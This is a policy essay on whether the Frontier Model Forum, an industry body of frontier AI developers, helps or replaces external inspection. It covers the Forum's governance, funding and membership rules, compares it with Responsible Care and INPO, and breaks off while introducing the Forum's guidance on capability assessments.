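# The Frontier Model Forum: A Bridge to External Inspection or a Substitute for It?

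## What the Forum is and what external inspection would require

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum writes guidance on safety practice and supports research. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to tell one another about weaknesses and threats they find.

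These are also the companies whose safety claims governments and researchers have most reason to check. Any check of those claims by outsiders counts as external verification, whether it is done by invited experts who test a model for a few weeks or by inspectors the company cannot turn away. A trade body can make such checks more likely by developing methods and getting competitors to accept the same terms, but it can also make them seem unnecessary. Judging which the Forum has done requires knowing what power it has over its members and what a real inspection would involve.

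### Founding and aims

On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum was launched, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: the Forum's four founders, Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The companies promised to test their models before release with outside experts as well as their own staff, to share information about risks, and to establish or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The commitments provided for no inspector and no penalty, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Founding the Forum fulfilled the promise of a common body, but each company still had to arrange outside testing of its own models. Amazon and Meta later joined the Forum, but Inflection did not.

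In a joint announcement, the founders gave the Forum four aims (Anthropic, 2023). It would advance safety research, partly to enable independent, standardised evaluations of models. It would also identify best practices and share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies. The fourth aim, less related to model safety, was to support uses of AI against social problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders emphasised a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. Their list of research areas also included "independent research access", a long-standing request from academics who want to study companies' models without working for them.

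The aims have since narrowed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, as it stood in September 2026, has three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. Climate and cancer are no longer included, and the focus is now on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. The September 2024 version of the page included "independent research" in the science mandate, but the word "independent" has since been dropped. The omission may not mean much, because the Forum's home page still listed both independent research and "independent, standardized evaluations" among its objectives in August 2026. Independent evaluation has been a stated goal since the Forum began, but research is meant to support that goal, and no member is committed to give an evaluator access.

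### Who governs, who pays and who belongs

The Forum is a Delaware corporation, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. Such organizations serve the common interest of a line of business. The Forum's first tax return covers July 2023 to June 2024, and Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6* reproduces it. Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director to the board, and no board decision needs anyone else's approval. The return lists four of the board's five voting directors as independent, but for tax purposes independence depends mainly on a director's pay from the Forum and dealings with it, so an employee of a member company can qualify. The company directors spent an average of one hour a week on Forum work.

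By December 2025 the board had six directors, one from each member, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Anthropic's director was its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's was its head of national security policy. The directors from Google DeepMind and Meta also held policy posts. Microsoft's was its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's was a director from its cloud business. Nobody on the board came from a university, a public authority or a civil-society group.

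The founders had planned for some outside advice. At launch they promised that within months the Forum would have an Advisory Board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. Reuters (2023) reported the promise again on 25 October, when the Forum named its first executive director, Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution. The Forum's *Our purpose* page repeated it in May 2024. In September 2024 the Forum still wrote that it would have a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society, but two years later that sentence was gone from the page. The Forum's *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no announcement of such a board, and its annual report names only the six directors.

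The Forum, then, most probably never set up the advisory board. The board may have met in private, but an industry body would have little reason to hide the one organ that was supposed to show its openness. Its absence is a limited loss, because the board would have had no right to enter a laboratory or read a test report. It was, however, the only permanent role for outsiders in the founders' design.

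Members' fees pay for the Forum. According to figures that Siviq reproduces, it took in $2.0 million in its first year, almost all of it from dues, and spent about $1.03 million, including about $402,000 on salaries and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Meserole started in October 2023, and the next employee did not start until March 2024. The Frontier Model Forum reports that revenue rose to $3 million in the 2025 financial year, but gives no headcount. Programmes took 55 per cent of spending in one of the two years and 61 per cent in the other, and administration took most of the rest. A budget of that size can support working groups and a steady output of guidance, but it would hardly pay for a standing team of examiners able to test the models of six large developers. The separate AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, is larger, at about $12 million,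 and draws on philanthropists as well as the founders.

The Forum's membership criteria have become more exact over time. At launch, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute. The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, covers only the next model to appear. The current definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still qualify. The Forum says it chose the looser wording to bring in more companies.

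The safety criteria, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page of June 2025, ask for evidence:

- The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
- It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a release.
- It must show that it supports safety research, "including both third-party evaluations and independent studies" of social impact.
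- It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

The criterion on research comes closest to external verification, but a company could plausibly satisfy it by paying for outside evaluation research without opening its own unreleased models to anyone. The criterion on reviews is stronger because it requires a process that can stop a launch, but the company runs that process itself. Applicants submit their evidence to the Forum, whose board consists of their competitors. The Forum does not publish applications or its reasons for accepting them, so it is unclear how strictly the board judges them.

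The membership page of June 2025 and the annual report of December 2025 list the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 post *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes executives from five members welcoming the new framework, but nobody from Meta. This is a weak hint that the membership has changed, and it doesn't show that Meta has resigned.

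Nothing the Forum has published gives it the power to inspect its members, and it has published no grades of them. Its framework for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, comes closest. It scores each technique by what it unlocks and how easily people can find and use it, but it doesn't score the companies whose models are jailbroken. The membership page sets conditions for entry but lists no consequences for a member that later stops meeting them. The Forum may have the power to expel members, since Delaware corporations with members can write this into their bylaws, but its bylaws are not on its list of publications, and a power that outsiders can't read about would do little to reassure them.

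### A lobby, or a safety body?

At the launch, the founders emphasized responsibility and shared expertise. Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke of companies' duty to keep AI safe, secure and under human control. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said AI needed oversight and governance, and that the companies had to agree on common ground. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected the Forum to coordinate best practices and share research. None of the four executives quoted in the announcement mentioned examination by outsiders.

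A less flattering account appeared within hours. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, a report for Fortune, Confino (2023) described the Forum as a trade organisation formed to craft new regulations and policies. Confino interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan counts any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking as lobbying, and he assumes that people who visit policymakers are there for their supporters, which for a company means its shareholders. He still thought lawmakers would need the companies' knowledge, because people inside a company know how it built a model and on what data, and regulators "will always be behind". In his view, regulators had the power to make rules and were responsible for preventing undue influence.

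The Frontier Model Forum has always maintained that it does not lobby. Its first tax return is consistent with this under a narrow definition, since the Forum answered yes when asked whether it had made only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less. Under Fagan's definition, however, the Forum does lobby. By July 2026 it had listed five submissions to US government consultations and one appearance before a congressional subcommittee. This is ordinary conduct for a trade association and may be useful to the officials who receive it, but it is still an attempt to influence policy.

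Confino wrote his article on the Forum's first day, so it shows how the Forum looked at the start but not what it went on to do. Fagan's remark about knowledge has held up better than the label. If regulators are always behind because they cannot see inside the companies, either the companies can tell them more, which is part of the Forum's purpose, or the regulators can acquire the right to inspect. Getting more information from the companies could prepare officials to use that right well, or it could persuade them that they do not need it.

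### What separates an inspection from an invitation

People in AI policy use "assessment", "audit" and "inspection" loosely, and a company that has had any of the three can say that outsiders have checked its model. The three differ in who picks the examiner, what gives the examiner the right of entry, what the examiner may see, who receives the findings, and what follows a failure.

Third-party assessment, in which outsiders test or review a model, is the weakest form of external inspection. The company typically picks the testers, gives them access under a contract, and decides whether they get the finished product, an early version or a version without safeguards. It also receives the findings, and may publish them, act on them or do neither. These assessments can be excellent, and skilled testers with a week of access may find faults that the developer's staff missed. A company that wants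 to know about such faults has good reason to hire them. But assessment by invitation cannot expose a company that does not want to know, because that company will invite nobody or choose less demanding testers.

An audit adds a standard by having a third party check the company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. In financial auditing, a listed company generally chooses and pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit, accepted standards govern it, and shareholders receive the opinion. The choice of examiner is therefore important, but it does not alone determine how useful a check is. A paid auditor with a strict standard and a duty to publish may tell the public more than an entirely independent tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement. An AI audit needs a standard precise enough for a company to fail it, and an industry body could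 write such standards.

External inspection, the strongest form, requires examination by a body that the company neither chooses nor controls, and that has a right of access and a duty to report to someone other than the company. In May 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the three companies would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated similar earlier agreements. The companies do not control CAISI, which had by then completed more than 40 assessments. But its access rested on voluntary agreements, and the office had no permanent legal standing. The arrangement resembles inspection in who does the examining, but it is still third-party assessment because CAISI has no right of access.

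The chemical industry already undergoes full external inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows international inspectors into commercial plants that handle chemicals with a possible use in weapons. Member states must declare such plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague routinely sends teams to check the declarations, whether or not it suspects a plant of wrongdoing. Its secretariat decides which plant to visit and who goes. A state can object to individual inspectors in advance, but the plant's owner has no say in the choice. Notice can be as short as 48 hours for some commercial plants. The inspectors see the declared plant and the relevant records, and they may take samples, under rules that protect trade secrets. They report to the inspected state and to the organisation's Director-General, who refers any doubts the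 state cannot resolve to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The full conference of members can suspend the treaty rights of a state that fails to correct a breach, and can bring grave cases before the United Nations.

| | Routine inspection under the Convention | The Forum's published powers over members |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | The treaty organisation's secretariat | The Forum appoints no examiners |
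| What gives the right of entry? | The treaty binds the state, and national law binds the plant | None |
| What may the examiner see? | The declared plant, relevant records, samples | Only what a member chooses to provide |
| Who receives the findings? | The inspected state and the Director-General; open doubts go to the Executive Council | No inspection findings; members exchange some information under their 2025 agreement |
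| What follows a failure? | Demands to correct it, suspension of treaty rights, referral to the United Nations | No published penalty; the published criteria do not mention expulsion |

The comparison has limits. A chemical inspector arrives with a declaration and can weigh, count and sample. There is no equally settled way to measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and an examiner would have to judge the company's tests as well as the model. The treaty also binds governments, which then bind their companies, and no comparable treaty exists for AI. The founders never presented the Forum as an inspection body, so it has not failed at a job it took on.

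The chemical case suggests that a fairer test of a trade body is whether it helps make external inspection workable, even if it does no inspecting itself. Chemical companies' associations do not carry out inspections. But during the negotiations, the main American association of chemical manufacturers supported the treaty and helped diplomats work out how inspectors could enter a plant without taking its trade secrets. Its members later came under the inspection regime that it had helped make workable.

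### Telling a bridge from a substitute

The Forum's founding papers, tax returns and membership rules are good evidence of its powers and fair evidence of its intentions. They show that companies control its board and fund it through fees, and that it has never published a right to enter anyone's premises. They cannot show whether the Forum changes what its members do. An organization can influence its members through persuasion or embarrassment even if it has no powers, and a fine mission statement does not guarantee any influence. Judging the Forum's effects requires evidence from its later record and some idea in advance of what would count as an effect.

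The Forum acts as a bridge if it makes external verification come sooner, go deeper or work better. The hard part is showing that the Forum caused the improvement. One good sign would be a member giving outside testers access it had earlier refused, following a common position in the Forum. Another would be independent examiners testing members' models with an evaluation method that the Forum had published or funded. A stronger sign would be a rule, in law or in the conditions of membership, that adopted the Forum's definitions and added a duty to admit examiners. Papers that recommend outside assessment are only weak evidence until a member changes its practice because of them.

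The Forum acts as a substitute if companies offer it, or governments accept it, in place of external verification. The clearest evidence would be a member or an official citing the Forum's work as a reason to reject or postpone compulsory inspection. In less clear cases, members might respond to a demand for outside scrutiny by sharing information among themselves, or the Forum might define assessment so loosely that a test by invitation counts as independent. Opposition to a particular law would prove little on its own, because companies opposed regulation long before the Forum existed and an inspection law can be a bad one. The sign to look for is self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, offered in return for being left alone.

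A third possibility is that external verification may have grown for reasons unrelated to the Forum, such as government testing bodies, new statutes or contracts between single companies and single evaluators. In that case the Forum would deserve neither credit nor blame. The best way to detect this is to compare members with non-members. In the agreements of May 2026, for example, xAI, which does not appear on the Forum's lists of members, accepted government testing at the same time as Google and Microsoft. If membership had been what led companies to agree, xAI should have refused or agreed later. However, this is only one case, and the Forum's guidance could have shaped how the government tests models even if it did not influence which companies agreed to the tests.

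These outcomes can also occur together. The Forum might improve the testing of models for biological risks, where companies and governments largely want the same thing, while weakening the case for a law that would let inspectors in uninvited. Its members may not agree on its purpose. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of them were planning a separate standards body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they would have had less reason to do if they thought the Forum was sufficient.

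## What other self-regulating industries lead us to expect

Other dangerous industries have written their own safety rules, and researchers have had decades to measure the results of some of them. The two best-studied programmes are American. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, cut their pollution no faster than other firms did. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, has a far better reputation. Member companies founded and funded both programmes, as they did the Forum, so industry founding and funding cannot explain why one worked better than the other.

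### Free riders and smoke screens

A company in a distrusted industry shares its reputation with its rivals. It benefits when they behave well, whatever it does itself, but bears the full burden of its own good behaviour. This tempts it to let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, pointed out that a firm can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining it. An association that imposes a demanding code on its members therefore risks losing them. Nash found that such codes had emerged in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Frontier AI plausibly fits that description, since the Forum itself requires members to acknowledge publicly that their models carry risks.

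Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two problems besides free riding. Adverse selection occurs when the worst performers are the most eager to join, because appearing to behave well helps most when a firm has something to hide. Moral hazard occurs after a firm joins, when membership has reduced the pressure on it and it stops trying. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms would respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders could use the differences to identify the bad ones. A shared code makes the firms look alike, but only as long as outsiders have no other way to measure what each firm does.

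Other scholars think a trade body can change its members without punishing them. Executives are embarrassed to report slow progress in front of their peers, engineers learn better methods at workshops, and a written code may gradually change what a company regards as its job. On this view, members should improve faster than non-members. If opportunism outweighs these effects, members should improve more slowly, or at least no faster.

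### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

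All of the association's roughly 180 member firms had to adopt the programme, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but did not specify what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but no particular amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

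King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because US law requires factories to report their toxic releases. Since 1987, factories above a certain size have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of each listed chemical they release. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because some chemicals are more toxic than others, they weighted each of 246 substances by the inverse of the spill size at which a firm must notify the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

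Big plants emit more than small ones, and makers of synthetic fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. To allow for this, King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry in that year:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, measured by its workforce. They estimated the coefficients separately for each branch and year. A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual emissions E and its predicted emissions E*. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted towards larger plants.

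Members were dirtier than average from the start. In 1990 a firm was more likely to belong if it was large, well known, concentrated in chemicals, or polluting more than expected for its size and branch of industry. Over the next six years, members' scores improved 0.045 a year more slowly than non-members' scores, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that stricter test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, and more confident that it did no good.

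King and Lenox's evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it looks. The trade association existed long before Responsible Care and imposed it on all existing members, so most of the 1990 members had not joined to hide behind the programme. They also found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join afterwards. The result fits better with an association that had dirty members and could not, or would not, make them change.

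The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to the firms outside it, which then felt more pressure than those inside. If so, comparing members with non-members can mislead, and the same caution applies to the Forum. When a body raises standards throughout an industry, its members may do no better than other firms, or even worse.

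Later work with more data found worse results for pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between members and non-members, they used factors that predict whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much a given plant pollutes. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

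Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they matched similar plants instead, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods point to a benefit, but its size is uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Shared advice is useful to a firm that already wants the result. If that explanation is right, the Forum should do better at helping members protect their models from theft than at persuading them to delay a launch.

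Responsible Care eventually let outsiders in. In 2002, when King and Lenox's findings were in the news, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme came with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. In this encouraging account, outsiders used public data to embarrass a trade body into accepting audits.

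The audits, however, seem to have changed little. Third-party certification became mandatory for members in 2005, and Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after that date. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Null results like these can miss a modest benefit. They are still a warning against treating an audit as sufficient, because the certifiers checked that a company had a working management system, and a company can have one and still pollute. If the Forum led its members to audits of that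 kind, it would be a bridge to inspection of little value.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the owners of every other American reactor. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as the presidential commission on the accident had recommended. Joseph Rees gives the first full account of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and regards it as a surprising success for self-regulation. He attributes that success to the shared risk described in the book's title. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the country against all nuclear plants, so each utility's future depended on its least competent peer.

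INPO sends teams to every plant to watch how the staff run it. The teams include people who have run reactors themselves, so they know where the problems lie and are hard to fool with paperwork. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 4. The public never sees the grades, but the heads of the other utilities see them at a yearly meeting of chief executives. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment among peers, but its members graded themselves and had much less reason to feel embarrassed.

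The utilities also had a financial reason to care. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, the operators insure one another. If an accident costs more than the insurance on the plant where it happened, every reactor owner has to contribute afterwards through what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls retrospective premiums. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on lessons for frontier AI, notes that the Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the owners do not bear the full cost of a disaster. Jack Devanney, who writes on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a partisan, and his scathing view of the NRC's inspectors needs discounting, but the insurance point explains why every utility joined INPO even though membership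 was voluntary.

All this was backed by the NRC, which King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could not close a reactor, but it could report what it had found to the NRC. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had done so twice in some twenty years, which was enough to make the threat believable. Each time, the NRC made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

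It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. His book gives better evidence of how INPO worked than of how large its effect was. The combination could also fail. In the autumn of 2001 NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. Senior officials held off, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report that SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* summarises. In February 2002 workers found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel that more than twenty years of peer inspection had not prevented.

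INPO would not count as external inspection in the strict sense, since the industry pays for it and it keeps its findings from the public. It never had to provide external inspection, because the government ran a separate inspectorate with a legal right of entry. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) covers the regulator's powers of inspection and enforcement, and INPO contributed a part on the industry's work. After more than four decades, the private system still works alongside the public one. Companies that cite INPO as a model for AI should also be ready to accept government inspection.

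### When a voluntary programme heads off a law

Firms may also regulate themselves to make a law less likely, which economists call pre-emption. Suppose, for example, that a law would cost an industry 30 and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. Without a voluntary programme, the firms expect to pay 0.6 × 30 = 18. With a programme that costs 10 and cuts the chance of the law to 20 per cent, they expect to pay 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16. They adopt the programme because they expect to save 2.

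If the law is worth 50 to the public, its expected value is 0.6 × 50 = 30 without the programme and only 0.2 × 50 = 10 with it. The programme must therefore be worth more than 20 for the public to gain. This assumes that if the law passes after all, the public gets the full benefits of both. If the law would instead replace the programme, the programme would deliver in only 80 per cent of cases and would have to be worth more than 25. A cheap programme is unlikely to reach either figure. The law in this example costs 30 and yields 50, so an equally good-value programme costing 10 would yield about 17, and the public would lose.

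*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) reaches a more favorable result because its model lets consumers decide whether to campaign for a law. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves. Consumers then make their decision, knowing that a campaign takes money and effort. If they campaign, both sides try to influence the outcome. Firms can therefore keep consumers out of politics by offering enough restraint that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Economists have long studied a similar game, in which an established company deters a competitor by overinvesting, which makes entry less rewarding. Voluntary restraint, by contrast, leaves consumers better off even if they campaign, but it benefits them more if they don't.

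Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign costs the public 25 and has a 60 per cent chance of producing a law worth 50. With no voluntary programme, the public expects to gain 30 − 25 = 5, so it campaigns. Now suppose the firms offer a programme worth 10, which the law would replace. The expected gain from campaigning is then 30 from the law, plus 4 from the programme in case the law fails, minus 25, or 9. Without a campaign the public gets 10, so it doesn't campaign, and it is better off than the 5 it would have expected with no programme. The firms also gain if the programme costs them less than the 18 they expected to pay.

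This is the core of the favourable result. Consumers give up the fight only if they are at least as well off without it, and firms volunteer only if it pays them, so both sides can gain once the cost of political conflict enters the account. Several assumptions carry the conclusion:

- Consumers can see how much the firms have really done.
- The firms cannot quietly drop the programme once the campaign has faded.
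- The people who decide whether to campaign are the ones who would suffer the harm, or represent them faithfully.
- Fighting is expensive. If a law cost the public nothing to obtain, there would be no saving to share.

Visibility matters most for AI. If the programme in the example is worth 3 but the public believes it is worth 10, the public doesn't campaign and gets 3, although a campaign would have brought it 6.2. Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on toxic releases, where anyone could look up the figures. They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases in response. This supports the claim that firms react to the threat, but it can't show that the public would strike a good bargain over something it can't measure.

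A law on inspection is the hardest case for the theory. If a voluntary programme prevents such a law, people lose the means of finding out whether they made a good trade, whereas if it prevents a limit on emissions, they can still read the published figures and change their minds. Firms also have a direct interest in avoiding inspection. Innes and Sam (2008) list the hope that regulators will inspect a cooperative company less often as one possible motive for voluntary pollution cuts.

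Sometimes, though, there is no law to head off. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models agreements in which a government offers firms help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. It argues that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when opposition has made a tax impossible, rather than a cheap way to pre-empt regulation, as earlier work had treated them. In that case, the voluntary scheme results from the lack of a law and did not cause it. The Forum's budget does not help to tell these cases apart. A company that spends heavily on a voluntary programme probably fears something worse, but a share of $3 million a year is so little for Google or Microsoft that they might pay it whether or not they thought a law was likely.

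### What made the difference, and what the Forum has

The comparison with INPO led King and Lenox to think that self-regulation may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". Outsiders have no reason to be strict to hurt a rival or lenient to protect a friend, but they must know enough to tell good performance from bad. In his article for the Tuck School, King adds that effective programmes provide a place to negotiate new rules as circumstances change. The Forum clearly provides this through its working groups and steady revision of guidance. It does much worse on the conditions that separate the two older cases.

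| Condition | Responsible Care, 1989 to 2002 | INPO | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion on paper; none by 2000 | Referral to the NRC; trouble with insurance | None published |
| Visible performance | Firms graded themselves, but the law made emissions public | Peers inspect, and other chief executives see the grades | No published grades and no common measure |
| A credible regulator | Government could punish breaches of the law, but did not enforce the codes | The NRC could inspect and shut plants | In the United States, federal testing by voluntary agreement |
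| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong, with shared liability as well | Partial, with no shared liability |

Shared reputation is the most debatable entry. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, which gives members some reason to watch one another. But the public could barely tell chemical firms apart, whereas AI companies are well known and compete partly on safety, so one can gain customers when a rival is embarrassed. Members also don't have to pay for harm caused by another member's model, whereas reactor owners share the cost of accidents at each other's plants.

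Antitrust law, as well as weak will, helps explain the missing sanctions. King and Lenox point out that it often limits how far competitors may go in penalising one another for breaking a collective agreement. If six companies punished a seventh for releasing a product too soon, a competition authority could investigate them. That is a good argument for letting someone outside the industry impose the sanctions. Neil Gunningham made a related argument about Responsible Care in *Policing Pollution* (1994), where he found that collective action problems weakened the scheme and recommended a tripartite arrangement instead of reliance on the industry alone.

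### How far the comparison holds

The Forum had six members on its last published list, far fewer than the chemical association. In a small group each company can see what the others are doing, and one or two may care enough about the common reputation to contribute more than their share. This favours the Forum and makes it more like INPO, but competition works against it. Regulation limited competition between the nuclear utilities, so a plant manager could share a lesson without giving a rival an advantage. The Forum's members are racing each other, and a company that delays a month for safety testing may lose its lead.

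AI also changes faster than a chemical plant or a reactor. INPO's inspectors can return to the same machine after two years and see whether the operators have fixed what was wrong. By then an AI developer will have replaced its model several times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on clinical trials and civil aviation, concedes that rapid progress keeps changing what an audit before release must assess. It also observes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. This disagreement probably matters more than the speed of change. King and Lenox needed a federal inventory, an official list of toxicities and ten years of reports to show that Responsible Care was not speeding up its members' improvement. Nobody has anything like this for frontier models, so the Forum could fail in a similar way,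 or succeed, without anyone noticing for a long time.

Researchers on AI governance have drawn mostly on the public side of these industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes work on nuclear liability, accident reporting, and the powers of the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration. *Catastrophic Liability* defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical constraints and discrete disasters, none of which apply to AI. It replies that it is comparing AI to civilian power stations. This is only half convincing, because a power station is also a large object in a known place, and people usually find out when it fails. A model can run in thousands of copies, and its harms may be hard to trace.

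Two cases cannot prove how a third will turn out, particularly when they differ from each other in so many ways. INPO had the regulator, shared liability, inspections and weak competition all at once, so nobody can say which of these it needed. But the cases do shift the burden of proof to the Forum, because its sanctions, grades and outside enforcement have more in common with early Responsible Care than with INPO. The Forum's good intentions do little to meet that burden, since the chemical companies had good intentions too.

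If the comparison with other self-regulating industries is sound, we would expect the Forum's members to cooperate most readily against thieves and misusers who threaten them all. We would expect them to be slower to let outsiders examine their own decisions, and to agree to it mainly when a government can insist. It would be strong evidence against the comparison if a member, at the Forum's urging and with no law in prospect, opened an unreleased model to examiners it had not chosen.

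## What the Forum's published guidance says about outside assessment

Like the early codes of Responsible Care, the Forum's guidance could leave conduct unchanged, because a company can endorse advice on outside assessment without giving outside assessors access. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it drew on its members' expertise and on the consensus it had developed. Its publications are therefore good evidence of what the member companies will agree to in print, but a joint description of good practice doesn't show which members follow it.

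On 10 September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The first brief is a primer on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Later briefs cover computer security, tests for biological and cyber risks, AI agents and, in May 2026, incident reporting. Only one of the 23 publications, a technical report from August 2025, is about outside assessment.

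### Testing by the company's own staff

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, all six Forum members and ten other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments mention outside evaluation, but they only require signatories to explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders. By April 2025 every member had published a framework, and the Forum began a series of technical reports on how to apply them.

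A framework typically has two stages. The company first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes both stages as work for internal teams. It adds that the final decision depends on how the company will deploy the model and on the broader risk landscape, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

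The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, describes three common ways to find out whether a model has reached a threshold:

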